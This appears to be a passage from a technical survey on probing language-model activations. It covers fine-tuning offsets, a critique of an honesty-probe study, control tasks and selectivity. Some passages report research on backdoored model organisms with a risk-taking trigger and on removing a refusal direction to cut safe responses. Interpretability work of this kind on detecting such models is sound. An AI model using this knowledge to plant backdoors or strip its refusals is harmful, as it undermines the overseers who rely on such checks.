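Splitting the data by prompt prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising prompts, but it doesn't prevent the probe from detecting fine-tuning when the two classes come from different models. The fine-tuned model's altered weights affect its activations on held-out prompts too. They can add nearly the same vector to every activation, whatever the text is about, and a linear probe can tell the two models apart using that vector alone.

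### How an adapter shifts every activation

A LoRA adapter changes the output of a weight matrix $W$ from $Wx$ to $Wx + BAx$, where $x$ is the input vector. The matrix $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $B$ uses those numbers as weights in a sum of its $r$ columns. With rank 16, every vector the adapter adds at that point in the network lies in the same 16 of the thousands of dimensions available.

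The inputs also have a lot in common. We can write each one as $x = m + \tilde{x}$, where $m$ is the average input over all kinds of text and $\tilde{x}$ is whatever is particular to this token. Then

$$BAx = BAm + BA\tilde{x}.$$

The first term is the same for every token of every text. Unless training leaves $BAm$ at zero, the adapter adds this constant offset even on text unrelated to the training data. The model adds each layer's output to a running total that it passes to later layers, so the offset reaches those layers too, and their adapters add further offsets.

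Training tends to produce a large offset when the examples share a theme. If every example is about baking, a constant shift towards baking vocabulary lowers the loss on all of them, so successive updates push $BAm$ in the same direction.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, measured the vectors that an adapter adds. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on tasks whose lessons carry over to new settings. In one task, for example, a model that had learned to pick risky options went on to describe itself as risk-taking. They put a rank-64 adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Among the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, the cosine similarity was almost always close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter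 was therefore adding vectors along nearly the same line whether the text concerned its task or a naval battle. (Absolute values hide whether some of the vectors pointed the opposite way, and cosines ignore their lengths.)

They call such an adapter a steering vector in disguise. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering vectors trained directly, without an adapter, worked at least as well as the adapters on three of the four tasks, although in two of those three the researchers added the vector only at particular codenames in the text.

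The fourth task was a backdoor, in which the model should take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Adding a vector to the final token of every prompt was enough to produce this conditional behaviour, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples like those used in training. So an offset can help cause a behaviour and still be present on inputs where the model behaves well. A probe that detected this offset would flag those harmless inputs too.

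### Nearly parallel activations that still separate

Fine-tuning usually changes activations very little as measured by cosine similarity, the most common measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared each copy's activations with the original model's on held-out examples. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the similarity was 0.996 in layer 7 and 0.960 in layer 22. For the other three tasks, it ended at 0.968 or higher in every layer measured.

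A cosine of 0.96 sounds as though the two models would be hard to tell apart. But cosine similarity compares the change with the whole length of the activation, while a probe compares it with the spread of the activations along one direction, which is much smaller. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector $\delta$ at right angles to an activation $h$, and the angle between the old and new activations is $\theta$. Then $\lVert\delta\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\tan\theta$. If the activations spread equally in all $d$ directions, their standard deviation along any one of them is about $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The distance between the two models' activations, in standard deviations, is therefore

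$$\Delta \approx \sqrt{d}\,\tan\theta.$$

Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 dimensions, which gives the following values.

| Cosine similarity | Length of the shift, relative to the activation | $\Delta$ | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 4.8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.96 | 29% | 9.9 | above 0.99999 |

The table covers only the case where every token receives the same shift, but real changes vary from token to token. After subtracting the average change, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the remaining, input-dependent variation in layer 7 in three of the four tasks, though only 17% to 33% in layer 22. Chopra trained all the weights, without adapters, so this concentration along one direction doesn't require a low-rank update.

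High cosines can also be misleading because a few coordinates of an activation often have very large values. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, declines to interpret raw cosines for this reason. If a few coordinates made up 96% of an activation's squared length, all the others could change to something unrelated and the cosine would still be about 0.96. Logistic regression probes usually work on standardised coordinates, so the few large ones don't dominate.

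The shift can be even smaller. In Zolfaghari's experiment, the average layer 1 activations of the two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were about 0.05 apart, while the average activation in that layer had a length of about 31, roughly 600 times as much. The probe's AUROC there was still 1.000.

### Honest and dishonest adapters

Zolfaghari used five base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of Gemma-2 (2B and 9B). The training questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, Zolfaghari trained the "honest" adapter on the first answer listed as correct and the "dishonest" adapter on the first plausible wrong answer, with at most 800 examples per adapter. The two adapters in a pair had the same rank (between 16 and 32), learning rate and random seed. Zolfaghari then averaged the activations over the tokens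 of each text and trained a logistic regression at every layer, using five-fold cross-validation.

The probes first reached 1.000 in layer 1 for Llama, layer 2 for Qwen and the smaller Gemma, and layer 3 for the larger Gemma. Pythia's score rose more gradually and peaked at 0.9997 in layer 23. The best scores were 0.16 to 0.28 higher than those for the original models.

Zolfaghari then applied the probes, without retraining them, to seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, including philosophy and college physics. The probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 for four of the models and 0.913 for Pythia. This transfer to new subject matter is much weaker evidence in the probes' favour than it would normally be. A probe that had learned the quirks of one dataset would tend to fail on another, but one that had detected only which adapter was active should transfer just as well,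 because the adapters and any constant offset they produce are the same whether the question is about physics or folk remedies.

Several other checks also can't show whether the probe found honesty or the adapter. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.495 to 0.500, but shuffling breaks the link between the activations and both of these, so we would expect a chance score whichever one the original probe had found. The length of the answers predicted the label no better than chance (0.487 to 0.522), and the variety of their vocabulary only slightly better (0.577 to 0.591). These results rule out some explanations based on the text, but they don't test whether the probe detected the adapter.

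### Adapters trained on unrelated data

To test for the fine-tuning trace itself, Zolfaghari trained two further adapters, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers, then trained a new probe to distinguish A's activations from B's. The probe scored between 0.992 and 1.000 in layer 1, and 1.000 in the best layer of every model. Neither adapter's training made it more honest than the other, so honesty cannot explain the separation.

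The offset mechanism can. A and B saw different examples, so their weights ended up slightly different and they add different constant vectors, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. A probe can separate the models using the difference $\delta_A - \delta_B$, which need not correspond to any concept at all. (The control results for the three random seeds of Gemma-2-2B are identical to four decimal places, so there was probably one control run for that model and five in total, rather than seven.)

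An error in the first version of this control shows how easily such scores go wrong. Zolfaghari became suspicious because the AUROC was so close to 1.0 for two models that were supposed to differ in nothing of interest. Short or formulaic answers had produced identical or nearly identical averaged activations, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies of the same vector in both the training and test folds, so the probe could memorise them, as it could with reused prompts. Zolfaghari confirmed this by searching for activations that matched bit for bit and checking which folds they were in, then kept each cluster of duplicates within a single fold. The scores of 0.99 to 1.00 were measured after this correction, so the trace was real.

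We can compare the size of this trace with the effect of the answer texts by converting each AUROC back into a distance in standard deviations, $\Delta = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$. The original models' scores of 0.72 to 0.84, which reflect only the wording of the answers, correspond to distances of 0.8 to 1.4. The lowest control score, 0.992, comes from two adapters that do not differ in honesty and corresponds to a distance of 3.4. Together, the wording and an arbitrary pair of adapters would be enough for nearly perfect separation. That leaves very little of the score for a representation of honesty to explain, though such a representation could still exist.

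Zolfaghari considers this control the study's most important result for other researchers and recommends requiring it in any study that compares two fine-tuned variants of a model.

### Whether the honesty direction is itself a trace

Zolfaghari nevertheless concludes that the honesty signal is largely separate from the fine-tuning trace. The main evidence is that the direction separating the honest and dishonest models is almost perpendicular to the direction separating A from B, with an average absolute cosine of 0.016 to 0.048. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and an average absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.

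| Model | Dimensions | Expected for random directions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The reported values are at most about three times those for random directions. Even that excess may mean little, because activations tend to vary mostly within fewer dimensions. In 500 dimensions, for example, the expected value for random directions would be 0.036.

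The more basic problem is that the comparison involves two different pairs of adapters. If the honesty direction were only the trace of its own pair, it would be $\delta_{\text{dishonest}} - \delta_{\text{honest}}$, which has no reason to line up with $\delta_A - \delta_B$. We would expect a cosine near zero in that case, and also if the direction were a real representation of honesty, so the measurement can't favour either hypothesis.

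Zolfaghari also removed the A–B direction from the activations and retrained the honesty probe. This raised the probe's log-loss by between 4% and 23% but did not much change how it ranked the examples. This test has the same weakness, because removing the trace of one pair of adapters leaves the trace of the other pair in place.

A better test would be to train several honest–dishonest pairs and check whether a probe from one pair works on another. The probe should transfer if it found a direction for honesty, but not if it found an accidental trace. Comparing only the angles between the pairs' directions would be less informative, because two directions can differ and still do the same job. When Wang and colleagues retrained steering vectors for the same task with different random seeds, the vectors often had low cosine similarity.

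In the main experiment, the honest adapter is always paired with correct answers and the dishonest adapter with wrong ones. Running both adapters on both sets of answers would also help, because it would separate the effect of the adapter from that of the answer. If the probe's score followed the adapter regardless of the answer, the probe would be detecting the trace of fine-tuning. If the score followed the answer within each adapter, the probe would be detecting something about the text, which could be its correctness or merely its style. This test requires no further training, only more passes through the existing models.

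### The paraphrase and steering tests

Two further results seem to count against the honesty direction, but both are hard to interpret. In the first, Zolfaghari reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. The AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. With 106 questions the standard error is at least 0.04, so most of these scores are individually compatible with chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the training questions.

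It would be surprising if the direction depended on the wording of TruthfulQA, since the same probes had transferred almost perfectly to exam questions in physics and history. The study's list of limitations contains another possible explanation. The original computing environment had been lost, and the adapters in the paraphrase and steering tests may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. If Zolfaghari applied the old direction to activations from new adapters, we would expect a score near chance if that direction was a trace of the old pair. The drop would then have nothing to do with paraphrasing and would be weak evidence that the direction was a trace. Deciding between these explanations would require the score for the original wording with the adapters used in the paraphrase test.

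In the steering test, Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest model's activations during generation to see whether it affected the answers. The strengths were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 times the average activation length, with 60 questions at each. An answer counted as wrong if it resembled the reference wrong answer more than the correct one. If the direction controlled honesty, the share of wrong answers should have fallen at negative strengths and risen at positive ones. No model showed a steady trend. In Llama, the share rose from 53% without steering to 80% at +1 and 78% at −1.

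The interventions were probably far too strong. At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as the activation, which in Llama's layer 1 was about 600 times the original distance between the two models. Much of the sampled output at these strengths was a single word or short string repeated dozens of times, and a similarity score means very little for such text. Even at a strength of zero, the measure counted 43% to 53% of the honest models' answers as wrong, which is about the rate expected from picking between the two reference answers at random. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the test, which seems right.

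### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The control with adapters A and B shows that fine-tuning leaves a trace even when the data has no relevant content. When the data has a narrow theme, the trace also carries information about it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as incorrect instructions for baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, and six learned to give hints about a secret word. The last was trained only on sequences of numbers, which still gave it a preference for cats.

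The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the organism's training. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's in the middle layer and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions. To interpret the resulting vector, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and looked at which tokens became likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the organism's training. For the organism trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered the cat-loving model with the vector, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about cat coffee.

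They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained on. With up to five queries to the models, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 queries. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovered the training domains of the same kinds of organisms from differences in the models' output scores, so the trace persists through to the output.

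These results suggest that a probe meant to detect misalignment may instead detect the subject of the fine-tuning data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice from the original model. The probe will probably have an AUROC close to 1, but it may well achieve this by detecting a constant shift in the activations towards stocks and investments, which would be present even when the model was answering a question about poetry. Someone who knew only the AUROC might conclude that the probe had found a representation of misalignment.

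Minder and colleagues think the offset is a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a theme, so the model can lower its loss by encoding that theme all the time. They tested this on organisms built from three small models by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

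This made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the offset were overfitting. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than the effect of replacing other directions. So the offset affects these organisms' output, unlike the information about the printer's inks in Yetman's map. But it represents something like "this text is about baking" on every input.

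If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Adding ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the trace much less readable, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less strongly with the extra data, which may explain some of the improvement.

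Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by adjusting the training so that all versions of an organism showed the behaviour about equally often. They then measured how often another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, could identify the behaviour. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour much harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but diluting the data is evidently not a reliable remedy.

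How an organism acquired its behaviour made a bigger difference. Szablewski and colleagues trained some organisms on the outputs of another organism that had a different base model. These were identifiable only 16% of the time, compared with 41% for organisms trained in the usual ways. The researchers suggest this may be because the usual training documents have an unnatural style that another model's ordinary answers lack.

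Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so narrow organisms are a poor guide to how easily one could detect problems in ordinary models. A trace is readable if someone can recover the training topic from the difference in activations. A probe could still separate a chat model from its base model, because a difference with no recognisable topic can separate two models perfectly, as it did for adapters A and B.

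### Old features and transferred probes

A fair amount of evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses features it already has, though it could also create a new internal variable that a probe separating the models might detect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only steering vectors improved mathematical performance nearly as much as training all the weights, for almost every combination of model and dataset. Because a steering vector is constant, it has little room to encode a new skill, which suggests that it amplifies abilities the model already had.

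In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied features directly using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuilds each activation as a combination of a few of them. They trained dictionaries on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of variation that the dictionaries failed to explain by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. On tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the dictionaries still worked, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 10% to 50%. They use the term "feature drift" to mean that features stay useful while the circumstances that activate them change.

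In a case study of refusal, they picked the 64 features in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B that harmful requests activated most strongly relative to harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the known direction for refusal. When they removed this direction from the activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. The same procedure using the base model's activations picked out mostly different features, and removing their combination lowered the share only to about 70%. Fine-tuning had thus connected existing features to harmful requests, and those features affected behaviour. This is much closer to a meaningful internal variable than a constant offset is. The evidence came from comparing harmful and harmless requests within one model and then intervening on its activations, whereas a probe that separates two models does neither.

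Fine-tuning changes some features that have no apparent connection to the task. Chopra found that 40% of the features that changed most in layer 22 after training on logical inference concerned computer code, although the task involved no code. A probe could identify the fine-tuned model from these side effects as easily as from anything the training was meant to teach.

If fine-tuning keeps most of a model's features, a probe trained on the base model should still work on the fine-tuned model. Tsatsos tested this with probes for harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning examples written by a stronger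 model. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. On the successors they changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and on a separate set of prompts by −0.015 to +0.053.

This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe loses only the part of the separation that moves out of its own direction. If rotation were the only change, the probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 82% to 86% in the distilled models. It actually kept 88% to 98%. Losing 12% of the separation would lower a probe's AUROC only from 0.90 to about 0.87.

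The fine-tuning trace did no harm here because each probe was comparing prompts within a single model. If fine-tuning adds the same offset $\delta$ to every activation, the probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot\delta.$$

If fine-tuning adds a constant offset $\delta$ to a model's activations, a linear probe with weights $w$ shifts its score for every prompt by the same amount, $w\cdot\delta$. Within that model, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. In a comparison between two models, only one class receives the offset, which can produce a perfect AUROC by itself.

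A constant offset can still disrupt a probe with a fixed threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same prompts in the distilled models. An offset along the probe's direction would produce this increase, but distillation may also have changed how the models process these prompts.

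## Control tasks and selectivity

Some of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn the task from the labels, using the activations only to recognise the inputs. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

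### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the activation for one word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task keeps the same sentences and set of tags but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which applies everywhere the word occurs. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, it is tagged as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run".

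Because the tags are random, no language model can have learned them beforehand, and the tag for "run" gives no hint about the tag for "walk". But each word keeps its tag, so a probe can still learn the task if it can recognise the word from the activation and store the tag that goes with it. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

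$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In a small example, the only tags are noun and verb. The training data contains "dog" and "tree" as nouns and "sing" and "run" as verbs. A coin toss for each word sets its control tag, giving verb for "dog", noun for "tree", verb for "sing" and noun for "run". The test data contains each of these four words twice, plus two new words, "lamp" and "bring", for ten in total.

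Suppose a model's activations record only which word is present. A probe can memorize the real tags of the four known words, which gives it eight correct answers, and on average it guesses one of the two new words correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. It can memorize the random tags just as easily, so it also scores 90% on the control task, and its selectivity is zero.

Now suppose the activations record only whether the word is a noun or a verb. The probe scores 100% on the real task, including the new words. On the control task, it cannot distinguish "dog" from "tree" or "sing" from "run", although the words in each pair have different tags. It therefore gets about half the answers right, and its selectivity is about 50 points. Selectivity distinguishes these two models much more clearly than accuracy on the real task does (90% against 100%).

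### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

Real activations contain both kinds of information. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer, which represents each word by itself, and two contextual layers, which also take the rest of the sentence into account. They trained linear and multilayer perceptron (MLP) probes on the first contextual layer, using about 40,000 hand-annotated sentences. The MLPs were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

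They also used a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "she ate soup", for example, "soup" depends on "ate". The control version randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: the answer is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning its score for a pair of words is linear in each word's activation.

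| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity was evidently much more useful for memorising than for tagging. Using a linear probe reduces memorisation but doesn't rule it out, since the linear probe still predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly. It has about 46,000 weights (1,024 inputs by 45 outputs), and a few common words make up much of any text, so it can label many words correctly by memorising the tags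 of the common ones.

Hewitt and Liang then tried six ways of constraining the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could each raise selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy. One MLP with a much smaller hidden layer kept 97.2% accuracy on the real tags while its control accuracy fell to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences worked less well for dependencies because it also lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular method, randomly switches off units during training. It did not reliably make MLPs more selective, although it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech.

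Selectivity near zero doesn't show that the probe's accuracy on the real task came from memorisation. Researchers train a separate probe for the control task, so the comparison shows how much a probe of that kind could memorise, but the probe for the real task may have relied on something else. In the dependency results, for example, the MLPs were three to five points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be available only to a nonlinear probe.

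Negative selectivity does not rule out real information in the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia models through training and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties, the length of a grammatical dependency and its depth in the sentence. The control task was easier than the real one because word identity is very easy to read from the activations. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training.

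### Why accuracy and selectivity rank the layers differently

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang confirmed the difference in accuracy but found that selectivity was higher for the second layer. They also tested an untrained layer, which processes ELMo's word embeddings with random weights.

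| Linear probe on | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, and it becomes harder to decode in layers further from the input. The first layer's 0.6-point advantage could therefore come from easier access to word identity, and so could the untrained layer's high accuracy. A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained layer, but it has less access to word identity, so it must be using something that ELMo learned.

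This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that their result only reopens the question. The result is also less general than they suggest. They describe the second layer as more selective for all their probes, but the bilinear dependency probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

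### Baselines from untrained networks

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy is available from the input and the labels alone. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used this baseline with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. When trained on all the labelled data, their probes tagged parts of speech with up to 97.0% accuracy from a trained language model and up to 93.8% from an LSTM with random weights. Giving every word its most frequent tag, without a network, was 89.9% accurate.

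The gap grew when they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences. Probes on the best trained network still reached 94.8% accuracy, while those on the untrained LSTM's first layer fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% for choosing the most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network were recognising neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words. Probes on the untrained network did better at this than those on any trained network, which fits the explanation well.

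Vargas and colleagues ran a test of this kind, using a random-weight GPT-2 for comparison. The results of such tests depend on how much data the probe is trained on, so a gap that is small with plenty of data may be large with little.

### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Zhang and Bowman reduced the training data, and Hewitt and Liang reduced the size of the probe, to make random baselines do worse by comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces both adjustments with a single measure. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels in some simple way, a short message is enough.

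In the online code, Alice sends the first few labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, where a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until she has sent all the labels. If there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, and the first block has $n_1$ labels, the total is

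$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} C_j,$$

where $C_j$ is the cost in bits of block $j$ under the probe trained on all the earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds. If a probe can only guess until it has seen 100 examples, and then gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the code takes $100 + 900\times 0.0145$, or about 113 bits. If a second probe needs 800 examples to reach the same accuracy, its code takes about 803 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second had to learn much more from the labels.

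In the variational code, Alice sends the probe too. She describes its weights by a distribution $\beta$, which can be vague about weights that need little precision, relative to a prior $\alpha$ agreed in advance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\big[C(w)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)$ measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, and here it is the code length for sending the probe. $C(w)$ is the code length for sending all the labels using a probe with weights $w$, and the code averages it over $\beta$.

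Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using an MLP with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First contextual | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

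On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because the embedding identifies the word but not its context, and only the real tags depend on context. The code for the random tags was still much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Training with the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

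They report that the variational and online codes agree, which is mostly true. One exception is the comparison of trained and untrained ELMo on deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was clearly shorter with trained weights (55 against 65).

### The case for the most accurate probe

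Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to weakening the probe at all. They see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this quantity, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. Choosing a less accurate probe because it is more selective therefore underestimates how much information the representation contains about the tag. On this view, it is a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned it.

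They also criticise the control task. A lookup table with no trained parameters can solve it, and because each word has only one random tag, the task lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting. Selectivity penalises memorisation, but people who know a language have memorised a great deal, including which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes often mistake "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun, an error that linear probes make less often. They suggested that the MLP combines signs of plurality and proper nouns in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so a linear probe would misrepresent ELMo's contents more often.

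Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the representation. A control function $c$ replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word that ignores its context. The gain is the information that this step removes:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R).$$

They compared BERT with fixed word vectors from fastText in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT's estimated gain ranged from −0.13 to 0.27 bits and was positive in only five languages. The true gain cannot be negative, because processing cannot add information, so the negative estimates must be errors from imperfect probes and limited data. For grammatical dependencies, the gain was positive in every language but at most about 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

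The case for selectivity is strongest when we ask what a model can do with its own activations. As we saw earlier, the activations contain all the information about a linguistic property that the sentence does, so a perfect probe would tell us about the language, not the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They also acknowledge that many researchers want to know how easy the information is to extract, and they recommend defining ease of extraction precisely. For a supposed deception variable, ease of extraction is clearly the better target, because later layers have to read the variable with limited computation. The mutual information I(T;R) would be high even if the only way to find the deception were to reread the whole conversation.

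Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels given the representation. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits $p$ closely, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction makes sense after all. Zhu and Rudzicz then show that both controls, if measured by loss, estimate $I(T;R)$ with errors of almost the same form, and conclude that the controls are equivalent. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, repeats this conclusion.

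I(T;R) is the same for every probe, so the equivalence depends on the remaining error terms. The argument about those terms assumes that control labels are independent of the representation. This holds for fully random labels but not for Hewitt and Liang's task, where the word determines the label and the activations make the word easy to recognise. If the labels were independent of the representation, no probe could have learned 71% or 93% of them.

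Selectivity and gain don't agree much in the experiments either. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, their rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because accuracy and loss correlate about equally weakly within each method. It seems safer to treat the two controls as measuring different things.

### Information beyond a baseline

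Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make ease of extraction precise by fixing a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$ is the loss of the best probe in that family:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big].$$

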